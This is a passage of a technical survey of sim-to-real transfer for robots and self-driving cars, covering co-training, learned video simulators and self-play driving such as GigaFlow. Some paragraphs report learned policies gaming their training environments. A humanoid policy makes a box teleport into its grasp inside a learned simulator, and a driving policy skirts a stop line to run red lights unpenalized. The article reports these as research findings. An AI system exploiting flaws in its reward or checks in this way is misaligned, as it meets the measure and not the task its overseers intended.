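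Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ measure how well the current situation, as the network represents it, and the action under consideration match the real and simulated demonstrations. With a simulated share of 99 per cent and equally good matches, the real demonstrations get a weight of 1 per cent. If $p_{\text{sim}}$ is a thousand times smaller than $p_{\text{real}}$, that weight rises to 91 per cent. So a policy trained almost entirely on simulated examples can still follow the real ones wherever they apply and use the simulated ones elsewhere. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with a policy trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. On the real arm, most of its actions still resembled the real demonstrations more closely.

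If the network separates simulated and real data completely, however, $p_{\text{sim}}$ falls to almost zero and nothing carries over from simulation. In a small artificial example, Lei and colleagues varied the mixture of simulated and real data and the distance between the two in the network's representation. The distance explained about half of the variation in error, and the mixture about a fifth.

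### A gain without a control

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DEXTERA*, built simulated scenes from a single photograph and trained policies for two robots with multi-fingered hands. For six tasks, they compared training in simulation alone with co-training on equal parts of simulated and real data. The policies were π0.5 and two smaller imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy:

| Policy | Simulation only, real success | Co-trained, real success |
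|---|---|---|
| ACT | 35.0% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 15.8% | 55.8% |
| π0.5 | 36.7% | 67.5% |

Each figure is an average over the six tasks, with 20 real trials per task. Co-training did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But both columns include the simulated data, so it cannot explain the improvement. The columns differ in the real data, about 30 demonstrations per task. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy on those demonstrations alone. If such a policy had succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, the simulator would have contributed a great deal, and if it had succeeded in 60 per cent, almost nothing. Neither result would be surprising, because policies trained on real data alone scored from 10 to 100 per cent in Wei's pushing task, depending on the number of demonstrations.

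Another test in *DEXTERA* hints at how the real data helped. Real robots replayed movements that had succeeded in simulation, and 343 of 390 replays succeeded. Since the movements mostly transferred, the simulation-only policies probably lost much of their success because real sensor readings led them to choose the wrong movements.

*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compared simulated data alone, real data alone, and mixtures of the two on physical robots, and reported that every type of policy benefited from mixing. Increasing the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 raised the success rate of one policy, XR-1, from 50 to 70 per cent on a difficult task. But another policy, ACT, stayed at zero on two tasks at every ratio.

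Kripner and Straka compared a π0.5 trained on 10,000 simulated chess moves and then fine-tuned on real ones with a π0.5 trained only on the real moves. They tested each policy in 25 real trials. With 32 real demonstrations, the policy with simulated training succeeded 7 times, and the other never gripped the king. With 128, the policy with simulated training succeeded 18 times and the other twice. With 256, it succeeded 14 to 17 times and the other 5 to 10 times, depending on the length of training. π0.5 had never trained on this model of arm before, so part of the benefit may come from learning how the arm moves.

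### Practising on the real robot

Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning on the real task. Starting from a simulation-trained policy avoids most of the falling and flailing of an untrained one, but it brings a different risk. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied that risk in more than 100 real training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car.

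The learning algorithm has two networks, the policy and a critic that estimates the future reward of each action. A critic trained in simulation overrates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which takes the robot into situations that were even rarer in the critic's training, so the critic's estimates get worse. Within a few rounds of this, the policy can unlearn the skill.

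As and colleagues counter this by updating the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps, so that the critic has time to adjust. When they updated both at the same rate, none of the three robots improved. They also mix older experience, from simulation or earlier real runs, with new real experience, starting at half and half and gradually moving to new experience only.

The arm had learned in simulation to find and lift a cube, but in the real world it often reached the cube and failed to grasp it. After about ten minutes of real-world training, including time for resets, it succeeded almost every time. A person still had to reset the robot after each attempt and monitor it for safety.

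### How much real data is still needed

Co-training uses simulation to reduce the amount of real data needed, rather than to replace it altogether as researchers had once hoped. In Wei's pushing task, 50 real demonstrations plus simulated ones did about as well as 150 real ones alone. In a harder task from Maddukuri and colleagues, the humanoid passes a Rubik's cube from one hand to the other by way of the table. The policy succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts with 50 real demonstrations, 30 per cent with 100 real ones, and 50 per cent with 50 real and 1,000 simulated ones.

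The saving depends on having simulated data for the right skill. When the team replaced the 1,000 demonstrations with prior data in which the humanoid used only one arm, the robot also used one arm on the real task and almost never succeeded. Tasks involving cloth and liquids are likely to gain less because these materials are hard to simulate.

One recent result suggests that some tasks need no real demonstrations. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid on three long tasks that combine walking with handling objects. Simulated data alone gave a success rate of 66.7 per cent, 20 percentage points higher than real data alone. The team had rebuilt the test site in the simulator from smartphone images, which may explain part of the advantage. People still had to steer the simulated robot through 45 demonstrations, and a new site needs new images.

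## Simulators learned from video

Co-training uses real recordings to teach the policy. Engineers can also use them to build the simulator, by training a neural network on video of a robot and the commands it received. The network learns to predict the next camera image from the latest images and a new command. A policy can then practise in this simulator by choosing an action, receiving the predicted image and choosing again. Researchers usually call this kind of simulator a world model.

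### Predicting the next frame

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built learned simulators for a two-armed robot. For each of six tasks, such as threading a rope through clips or sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray, one person recorded about 600 short episodes of loosely structured play in around six hours.

One network learned to compress each image into a small grid of numbers and to restore it. A second network, $F$, learned to predict the next compressed image from the previous $N$ images and commands:

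$$\hat{z}_t = F(z_{t-N},\dots,z_{t-1};\; a_{t-N},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ is a compressed image and $a$ is a command. The software adds each prediction to the inputs, drops the oldest image and predicts again, so the network soon works almost entirely from its own output. The team therefore added a little noise to the input images during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect ones. The simulator produced 15 images a second on one consumer graphics card.

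A simulator learned from video has no separate values for shape, mass and friction, so researchers don't have to measure friction but also can't set it to a chosen value. It outputs only images, so a person or another network has to judge from them whether the task succeeded. With a physics engine, a program can read the object's position directly. The learned corrections for ANYmal and the G1 humanoid kept the physics engine and adjusted its motors or commands. Video translators such as Cosmos Transfer change only how movements look after a physics engine has computed them.

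### World-action models

A world-action model also predicts video, but it is a policy, not a simulator. One network outputs both the robot's next movements and the camera images that should follow. The robot carries out the movements, and no policy practises inside the predicted video. Predicting the images helps train the network, because it learns from how the scene changes as well as from the demonstrated actions.

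Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, trained such a policy entirely on simulated demonstrations, about 800 per task. They used an ordinary physics simulator and randomized its textures, lighting, cameras and object positions. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in five of ten attempts at lifting a banana, five of ten at lifting a brick, two of ten at opening a drawer and two of ten at putting a strawberry in a bowl, an average of 35 per cent. A smaller policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task averaged 25 per cent. The difference is only four successes in 40 attempts, and the team did not train the same network without video prediction, so it is unknown how much the video contributed.

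Pretrained video models can support much better policies than this. *X-World* (2026) describes one such policy, which succeeded in 98 of 120 real trials across six tasks, compared with 54 for π0.5.

### Ropes, piles and gravel

Learned simulators are attractive mainly because they need no hand-written model of the material. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, list gravel, the tab of a drinks can and a folding T-shirt as things that are hard to reproduce in a physics engine. A video model can learn from recordings how such things move. The recordings also capture real lighting and reflections, which narrows the perception gap, and a simulation can start from a photograph of a real scene.

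In the sliding-block example, a network trained on footage of the real table could learn that a block pushed to 2.21 metres per second slides 62.5 centimetres, without anyone measuring the friction.

Wang, Syed and colleagues tested whether generated experience can replace real demonstrations. A person controlled the simulated robot through a handheld device and recorded 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers trained policies on these or on 100 real ones and compared the average scores over five tasks, which included the rope and the pile:

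| Policy | Generated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The generated demonstrations worked about as well as real ones for two of these policies and clearly worse for π0.5. They did not reduce the amount of real recording, since each simulator needed 600 real episodes to replace 100 real demonstrations. Play is easier to record than careful demonstrations, but the method would save labour only if one simulator served many tasks or produced far more data.

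### Testing Gemini's policies in Veo

Learned simulators can also test policies trained elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) further trained Veo 2, the company's video generator, on robot recordings. Given a view of the scene and a series of planned robot poses, the adapted model generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy plans its next movements from those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then marked each video as a success or a failure.

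The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the eight accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The simulator predicted that soft toys would disrupt the policy least and unfamiliar objects most. Tests on real copies of the edited scenes gave the same result. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

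Some tests would have been dangerous to run on a real robot. When the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, the simulated gripper touched a person's hand near the block. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team reproduced both mistakes on the real robot using props.

Ranking policies is the best-established use of learned simulators. *Ctrl-World* (2025) also reports accurate rankings, from a model trained on 95,000 recordings. Wang, Syed and colleagues found that policies that did better in their simulators generally did better on the robot. Their simulated scores were slightly too high on three of four tasks, while Veo's were too low, so a team can use such a simulator to choose between policies but not to predict how often one will succeed.

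Ranking policies can tolerate some simulator errors. If objects vanish in a tenth of the generated videos, every policy loses some successes, but their order may not change. The policies had also trained outside the simulator, so they could not have adapted to its errors.

### Drift, missing failures and unseen forces

Because each prediction builds on earlier ones, small errors accumulate. At 15 images a second, a block that moves one millimetre too far in each image is 12 centimetres out of place after eight seconds. The Gemini Robotics Team lists generating consistent episodes of a minute or more as an unsolved problem. Wang, Syed and colleagues ran their models for over ten minutes, but each model covered one task, and they restricted the robot's movements for some tasks.

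Contact with objects causes more obvious errors. The self-driving industry has found that video models can already generate long, consistent driving scenes, but *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) describes manipulation videos in which objects disappear, or duplicate when the robot grasps them. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

Yin and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. If every recording of the sliding block showed a good push that stopped on the mark, a network could learn that blocks stop on the mark however hard the robot pushes. To record more failures, the team let a robot play by itself for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. A vision-language model proposed tasks and a general-purpose policy attempted them. The researchers then trained one simulator on six hours of this play and another on six hours of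 human demonstrations, and scored both on a standard measure of how different two images look. For missed grasps, the error was 0.066 with play data and 0.080 with demonstrations. For successful grasps, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.082 and 0.084.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness with a physics simulator, which could replay any command from the same starting point and show the correct outcome. The study tested six video models trained on demonstrations. When the commands departed from the demonstrated ones, the error in the gripper's path grew by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of videos with visible defects rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the wrong videos looked entirely plausible. Training on a wider range of commands reduced the errors but did not remove them.

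More video does not solve the problem of forces, because a camera does not record them. A grip slightly too weak to hold the bottle described earlier looks the same as one just strong enough, until the bottle moves.

Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested whether 13 image, video and robot models encode force. They froze each model and trained a simple readout to estimate, from its internal values, the force that a sensor had measured during the filmed movement. Most readouts could detect contact, but none explained more than 17 per cent of the variation in contact force. On recordings of people opening drawers and doors with an instrumented gripper, most were less accurate than always guessing the average force. Of four models with additional robot training, only one tracked changes in force better than the model it was based on, and only on one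 of the two datasets.

The best of the 13, V-JEPA 2.1, predicts an abstract summary of missing video instead of its pixels. After further training on measured forces, the share of variation explained on robot recordings rose from 10 to 23 per cent. This is indirect evidence about simulators, because a readout shows what information a network holds about a video, not how well the network predicts what happens next.

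### Practising inside the predictions

Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch in learned simulators, without demonstrations. In one task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy exploited the simulator in two ways. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box drifted towards it.

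The team ran the cheating policies on the real robot, where the tricks failed, and added the recordings to the simulator's training data. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of recordings to 16.5 hours of play, the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. In simpler tasks, an arm pushed a T-shaped block into place in 9 of 10 attempts, and a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a goal in 9 of 10.

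*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows why such cheating is hard to rule out. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, a simulator that fails to distinguish some better policies from worse ones must also reverse the order of at least one pair. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which every policy scores the same. The proof applies to any imperfect simulator, including a physics engine. It doesn't show that training will find a reversed pair, though in Amigo's case training did.

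Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, combined both kinds of simulator. Their G1 humanoid had to put a bottle in a box on a table, carry a bottle to a basket on the floor, and lift a basket onto a table. The policy first learned from 200 demonstrations per task in a physics simulator. The team then ran it on the robot, kept ten successes and ten failures per task, and used them to adapt a video model. Reinforcement learning continued inside that model, with another network estimating the robot's progress from the generated images. Each result comes from 20 real trials:

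| Training after the demonstrations | Bottle in box | Bottle in basket | Basket on table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| In the physics simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| On the 20 real recordings | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| In the learned simulator | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

The third row is a poor proxy for practice on the robot because the policy trained only on the recorded attempts and never tried anything new. Chen, Lin and colleagues suspect that training in the physics simulator hurt performance because the policy exploited remaining differences between the simulator's images and the real camera's, but they did not test the effects of images and physics separately.

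The result in the last row also relied heavily on the physics engine, which supplied the demonstrations and 11 hours of simulated play for the video model. The engine calculated the robot's body movements while the video model generated the view. Without the simulated play, the average fell from 75.0 to 63.3 per cent.

Learned simulators are also slow. Each task used 480 generated attempts of up to a minute each, or at most eight hours of robot time in total, and training took about 12 hours on eight high-end processors. Rudin's simulated robots gathered about a hundred times as much practice in under 20 minutes on one graphics card.

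### Variety and contact

Good evidence supports using generated experience to supplement real data. In *WorldSample* (2026), adding it to reinforcement learning on real robots raised the average success rate over five tasks from 56 to 82 per cent. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model to raise a policy's average over four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that generated videos may help by adding visual variety even when the robot in them moves incorrectly, so these gains do not prove that the simulators are accurate.

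It has not been established that simulators learned from video can replace physics engines for contact-rich training. The successful policies above pushed blocks, lifted a box and carried bottles, which all allow errors of several millimetres. The assembly policies trained with physics engines worked to fractions of a millimetre. Wang, Syed and colleagues generate images 128 pixels wide, so if an image covers half a metre of table, each pixel spans about 4 millimetres, and the image would hardly change whether a peg was in the hole or beside it.

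Touch sensors could supply some of what the camera misses. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) adds their readings to the simulator's inputs so that it still has information about contact when the hand hides the object. In *ContactWorld* (2026), a comparison across 12 contact-rich tasks with 900 physical trials, touch generally slowed the build-up of prediction errors but did not raise the robots' success rate on every task.

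## Simulation in self-driving cars

A car that drives well touches only the road, so a driving simulator can leave out most of the contact physics needed to simulate robot hands. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, a simulator built at Apple that detects when two vehicles overlap but doesn't calculate the physics of the crash, because any crash counts as a failure.

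The car's own motion is also fairly easy to simulate. GigaFlow uses the bicycle model, which replaces the four wheels with one steered wheel in front and one fixed wheel behind. If the wheels are a distance $L$ apart and the front one turns by an angle $\varphi$, a car driving at speed $v$ follows a circle of radius $r$ and needs a sideways acceleration $a$ from its tyres:

$$r = \frac{L}{\tan\varphi}, \qquad a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

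An error in the simulated tyre friction makes little difference when a car corners well below its grip limit, as with a walking robot whose feet don't slip. Everyday driving mostly stays in that range. For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 5 degrees follows a curve with a radius of 32 metres. At 10 metres per second it needs a sideways acceleration of 3.1 metres per second squared, and tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 can supply 6.9. At 15 metres per second it needs 7.0, so it slides wide.

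The difficulties in simulating driving lie outside the car. Other drivers react to what it does, and nobody has equations for how they behave. Dangerous moments are rare. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, or more than 16,000 hours of driving at 50 kilometres an hour. The sensors also have to cover whole streets, in any weather, at distances of a hundred metres or more.

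### Early driving simulators

Researchers were training self-driving systems on simulated images before most work on robot learning began. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. It received a coarse video image of the road and an even coarser laser scan, and chose one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes because photographing real roads in enough different conditions would have taken too much work. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

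Pomerleau later dropped the drawn roads and trained ALVINN on camera images while a person drove. But a person who stays in lane never shows the network how to get back into it, so Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, as if the van had strayed, and paired it with the steering that would bring the van back.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues gave researchers a shared test bed in 2017 when they released CARLA, an open-source simulator of small towns with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. They used it to compare ways of training a network to drive from camera images. A network that imitated 14 hours of driving did clearly better than one that had practised by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of 12 days. Later work showed that 12 days was far too little, but practising longer would have taken a lot of computation because every image had to be rendered.

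A year later, in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues transferred a driving policy from CARLA to a real vehicle. They split the driving system into three parts. One network, trained on real street photographs, marked which pixels were road. The driving policy, trained in CARLA, received only these markings and output points for the vehicle to aim at. An ordinary controller then steered towards those points. Because the policy did not receive raw images or command the motors directly, differences between simulated and real images and motors mattered much less. With no further training, it drove a one-fifth-scale truck in a variety of conditions on two continents.

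### Copying human drivers

Car companies record large amounts of human driving, and the obvious way to use these recordings is to train a network to imitate the drivers. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tried this in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) with 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. A network trained only to imitate predicted the human's next moves well on recordings, but when it was driving, it could not handle simple situations such as a parked car in the lane.

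The difference comes from who controls the car. Suppose a policy steers half a degree too far to the right at 15 metres per second. On a recording, each prediction starts from where the human actually was, so the error stays at half a degree, which looks excellent. When the policy drives, the car drifts 13 centimetres a second. A two-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in less than six seconds, and the data contain no examples of a human driver recovering from that position.

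A simple model shows how quickly this adds up. Let the policy make a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. If it recovers at once, it spends about $\epsilon T$ steps in trouble. If it never recovers, a mistake spoils every step that follows, and the expected number is about

$$\frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With one mistake per thousand steps and a drive of 100 steps, the first figure is 0.1 and the second is about 5. The second grows with the square of the number of steps, which is also why the simulation lemma's bound is so loose. Both assume that nothing brings the system back on course.

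Bansal and colleagues therefore taught the network to recover by moving the car off its recorded path in the data and adding a smooth return, much as Pomerleau had shifted his images. They also directly penalized collisions and leaving the road. They found that the network could use the car's own recent motion as a shortcut. A car that is already slowing usually keeps slowing, so recent motion predicts braking well on recordings, but in closed loop the network itself has to start braking. They removed the motion history from half of the examples. The resulting policy handled the simulated test situations much better and also drove a real car.

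Testing such a policy also requires more than recordings. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai compares a replayed log to stepping into a video, where traffic moves but does not react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it.

### Traffic made of copies

GigaFlow needs neither the recordings nor a model of other drivers. It uses self-play, the method behind the strongest chess and Go programs, in which a policy practises against copies of itself. Every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation runs the same network, and all of their experience trains it.

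Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, on one of eight synthetic CARLA maps that the software stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants. The network receives lists of numbers rather than images. These include the positions of nearby lane points and road edges, the state of traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of the nearest road users. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes to the car's forward and sideways acceleration. It earns reward for reaching points along its route and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and jerky driving.

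Each copy gets different weights on these rewards, because copies that all drove alike would be poor preparation for real traffic. The cars range from reckless, with almost no penalty for a collision, to timid, with a heavy one. Each knows its own weights but not the others', and has to cope with whatever they do. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5 per cent of the drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake hard for no reason. As a result, emergencies that a real driver might meet once in years are common in the simulation.

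Some details of GigaFlow's simulated world exist only to suit the learning algorithm. For example, no red light lasts more than ten seconds, because the algorithm discounts later rewards, and a car might get more reward by running a long light than by waiting. At GigaFlow's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3 per cent, and a one-minute wait reduces it by 18 per cent.

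One training run simulated 9,500 years of driving, with a trillion decisions, in less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about five times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by August 2026. At the team's figure of under five dollars per million kilometres, the run cost less than 8,000 dollars.

Most of those kilometres offered little to learn from. When an action turned out almost exactly as well as the critic had estimated, the software dropped that sample, which removed about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubled the training speed. The remaining volume still mattered in the team's tests of merging. Where an obstruction squeezed several motorway lanes into one, cars in the left lane still got through unreliably after ten billion decisions, but every car got through after a hundred billion.

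Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran one policy on three outside benchmarks, without training on any of the benchmarks' recorded driving:

| Benchmark | Best earlier driver | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, from recordings in four cities | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, from Waymo's recordings | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

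The nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive than the CARLA results, because the policy had trained on variants of CARLA's maps but had never seen the streets in the other two benchmarks. On Waymax the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided five of these collisions. More than half of the 187 happened because cars following the benchmark's simple traffic rules did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into it.

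Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 17.5 years of simulated driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. For comparison, they give the human average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and 24,800 kilometres from a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco. But the simulated figure comes from copies of one policy driving among each other, with little noise, every car set to put safety first, and perfect knowledge of where the others were. It measures how rarely such a policy fails when its surroundings match its training. The researchers say that all of their work took place in simulation, and that claims about real roads have to wait until the policy is transferred to real vehicles.

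### Trying it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each network trained for eight to ten days on a single processor. In that time, one accumulated 630 years of simulated driving and the other, a slower design called a Transformer, accumulated 57 years.

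On the three sets of CARLA routes, these policies scored between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for GigaFlow. They did much better on Waymax, where each scene lasts only eight seconds, scoring 93.6 and 96.4. CARLA's score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every offence. Running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7, so a car that finishes the route but runs three red lights scores 34.

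Much of the low score came from a difference between the training simulator and CARLA. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations, and in about 84 per cent, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. The policy was obeying the training simulator's rule, which penalized a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA instead penalizes a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

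In the other 16 per cent, the policy exploited a loophole in the reward. The simulated stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the light without penalty. Perfect simulated physics and sensors would not have prevented this. It is unclear why GigaFlow's cars hardly ever did the same, since Sisask and colleagues believe GigaFlow's traffic lights and penalty worked almost the same way.

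Too much differed between the two projects for the scores to show that self-play fails to reproduce. GigaFlow's networks were about ten times larger and had 15 to 170 times as much driving experience. *Pictura* (2026), a project that also builds on PufferDrive, notes that the released software lacks several of GigaFlow's features. The Tartu cars had also never trained on CARLA's maps, and they often stopped halfway through its tight turns. Experience alone explains little, though, because the network with 57 years of driving did about as well as the one with 630.

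The simulator multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which it hid from the policy. Without this variation, the cars steered too much or too little in CARLA, whose vehicles respond in more complicated ways, and made no meaningful progress. The policy, a Transformer without memory, could not infer the factors from earlier moves, so it must have learned to watch the car's position and keep correcting. Domain randomization can produce this kind of tolerant policy. GigaFlow varied these responses more widely but gave the policy each car's values.

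The team also had to add friction to the simulator, because in early runs the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage.

### Who goes first

Drivers also rely on conventions, and self-play gives the policy little reason to learn human ones. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed its behaviour in one of the 63 cases.

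The reward does not favour either car going first. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, they lose time, so one has to wait for the other. Two copies of the same network, after centuries of simulated practice together, can settle on any convention that works. A human on the main road has not practised with the network and expects the side-road car to stop.

The policy showed the same weakness with pedestrians. When a simulated person waited at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 per cent of cases. When the person was already walking, it avoided them 85 per cent of the time, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front of them the other 15 per cent. The policy had learned not to hit people because collisions reduced its reward, but it received no reward for letting them go first.

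*SPACeR* (2025) describes this drift from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It trains a second model on recorded driving and rewards the policy for behaving as that model predicts a human would. Sisask and colleagues suggest extra reward terms for some rules, such as a penalty for passing waiting pedestrians, but could not find a general way to compute whether a car had properly yielded at a stop line. For such rules, they also suggest using human data.

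Researchers have therefore added human recordings to a method that was meant to work without them, though they may need only a small amount. GigaFlow, which used none, scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. The best entrant trained on human data scored 0.66, and the recorded drivers themselves scored 0.72.

### From lists of objects to camera images

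Neither GigaFlow nor the Tartu policies process images, so on a real car they would depend on other software to find the lanes and vehicles. Sisask and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using their policies, because real detections contain errors and walls hide other cars.

Several 2026 projects train the perception as a separate step, in the spirit of Müller's truck. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy first learns to drive from simple, abstract pictures of the simulated world. The researchers then collect pairs of images, a real camera picture and an abstract rendering of the same scene. A second policy receives the real picture, and training adjusts its perception to reduce

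$$D(p_2,\,p_1) + \lambda\,\|e_2-e_1\|^2.$$

Here $p_1$ is the path that the first policy plans from the rendering, $p_2$ is the path that the second plans from the camera picture, and $D$ measures how far the two paths differ. The lists of numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the networks' internal descriptions of the scene, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference between them counts. The training uses no human driving data. The method resembles the teacher-student training of walking robots, with the abstract picture serving as the privileged information.

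*TerraTransfer* (2026) also trains without human demonstrations. Its teacher trains by self-play on real city maps, using only the shape of the roads and not the recorded traffic. *Pictura* instead renders a view from each car's position during self-play, which is possible only because the images are so simple.

Realistic images would narrow the perception gap further but take much more computation to produce. GigaFlow learns from 1.2 million decisions per second, far more than any photorealistic renderer could support on the same hardware. *SimScale* (2025), which trains driving policies on a mix of real and realistic simulated scenes, identifies the computation needed for interaction and the realism of the images as the limits on combining self-play with simulated sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect that spreading the work over many more machines will make the combination feasible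 within a few years.

### Simulation-trained policies in real vehicles

Few policies trained in simulation have driven full-size cars, and the tests have been small. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), Bewley, Rigley and colleagues at the British company Wayve translated between simulated and real images so that one policy could use both. With this policy, a full-size car followed lanes on rural and urban roads.

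In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a policy from CARLA to a Ford E-Transit electric van in Madison, Wisconsin. In CARLA, the policy had learned from a perfect overhead map of its surroundings, with 14 layers for different kinds of information. The van has one forward camera, so the team used an existing network to label the pixels in the camera's images and projected the labels onto the ground to draw a similar map.

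The projection places a point on the road using the camera's height and focal length. If the camera is at height $h$ above a flat road and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a road point that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon is $fh/y$ away. For a camera two metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a road point 20 metres away appears 100 pixels below the horizon. If the van pitches by one degree, as it can when braking, the picture shifts by 17 pixels, and the same point seems to be 17 or 24 metres away, depending on the direction of the shift. The projection also misplaces anything above the road. A point one metre up on a car 20 metres ahead seems to be 40 metres away.

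The policy's commands had to be converted too, because the same steering command turns a van differently from CARLA's simulated car. The team had the policy output physical quantities that software could convert for any vehicle. They then retrained it in CARLA in two stages, first with the new commands and then with the less perfect maps. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes, and the team used no real driving data to train the policy.

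The van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and stopped at a stop sign. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair for one vehicle in three kinds of situation. They also describe it as among the first transfers of its kind, but that category covers only policies trained in CARLA with rewards from a vision-language model. The test shows that such a policy can transfer to a real road with simple geometry and no learned image translation, but not how often the van would fail in ordinary traffic.

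### Simulation in the industry

Companies that run vehicles commercially combine simulation with large amounts of recorded driving. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company first trains its driverless-truck software on more than seven million miles of expert driving, then uses self-play to expose it to dangerous situations. Engineers create these situations by giving many vehicles conflicting goals, for example by ordering 60 per cent of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time. When the truck drives, the trained network proposes several paths, and a separate layer of checks rejects any that would lead to a collision or break other basic constraints.

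PlusAI claims that its software's safety is "moving beyond human capability". It gives no road results to support this, only simulated driving and the argument that more practice with rare events must help.

Waymo has driven the most, with more than 200 million miles covered without a human driver by August 2026. The company reports tens of billions of simulated miles but does not make clear whether that is a weekly figure. Either way, it has simulated at least a hundred miles for every real one. A trained model called the Critic searches both real and simulated driving for bad behaviour, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can concentrate on the difficult cases. Like PlusAI, Waymo has a separate onboard system that can reject the driving software's plans.

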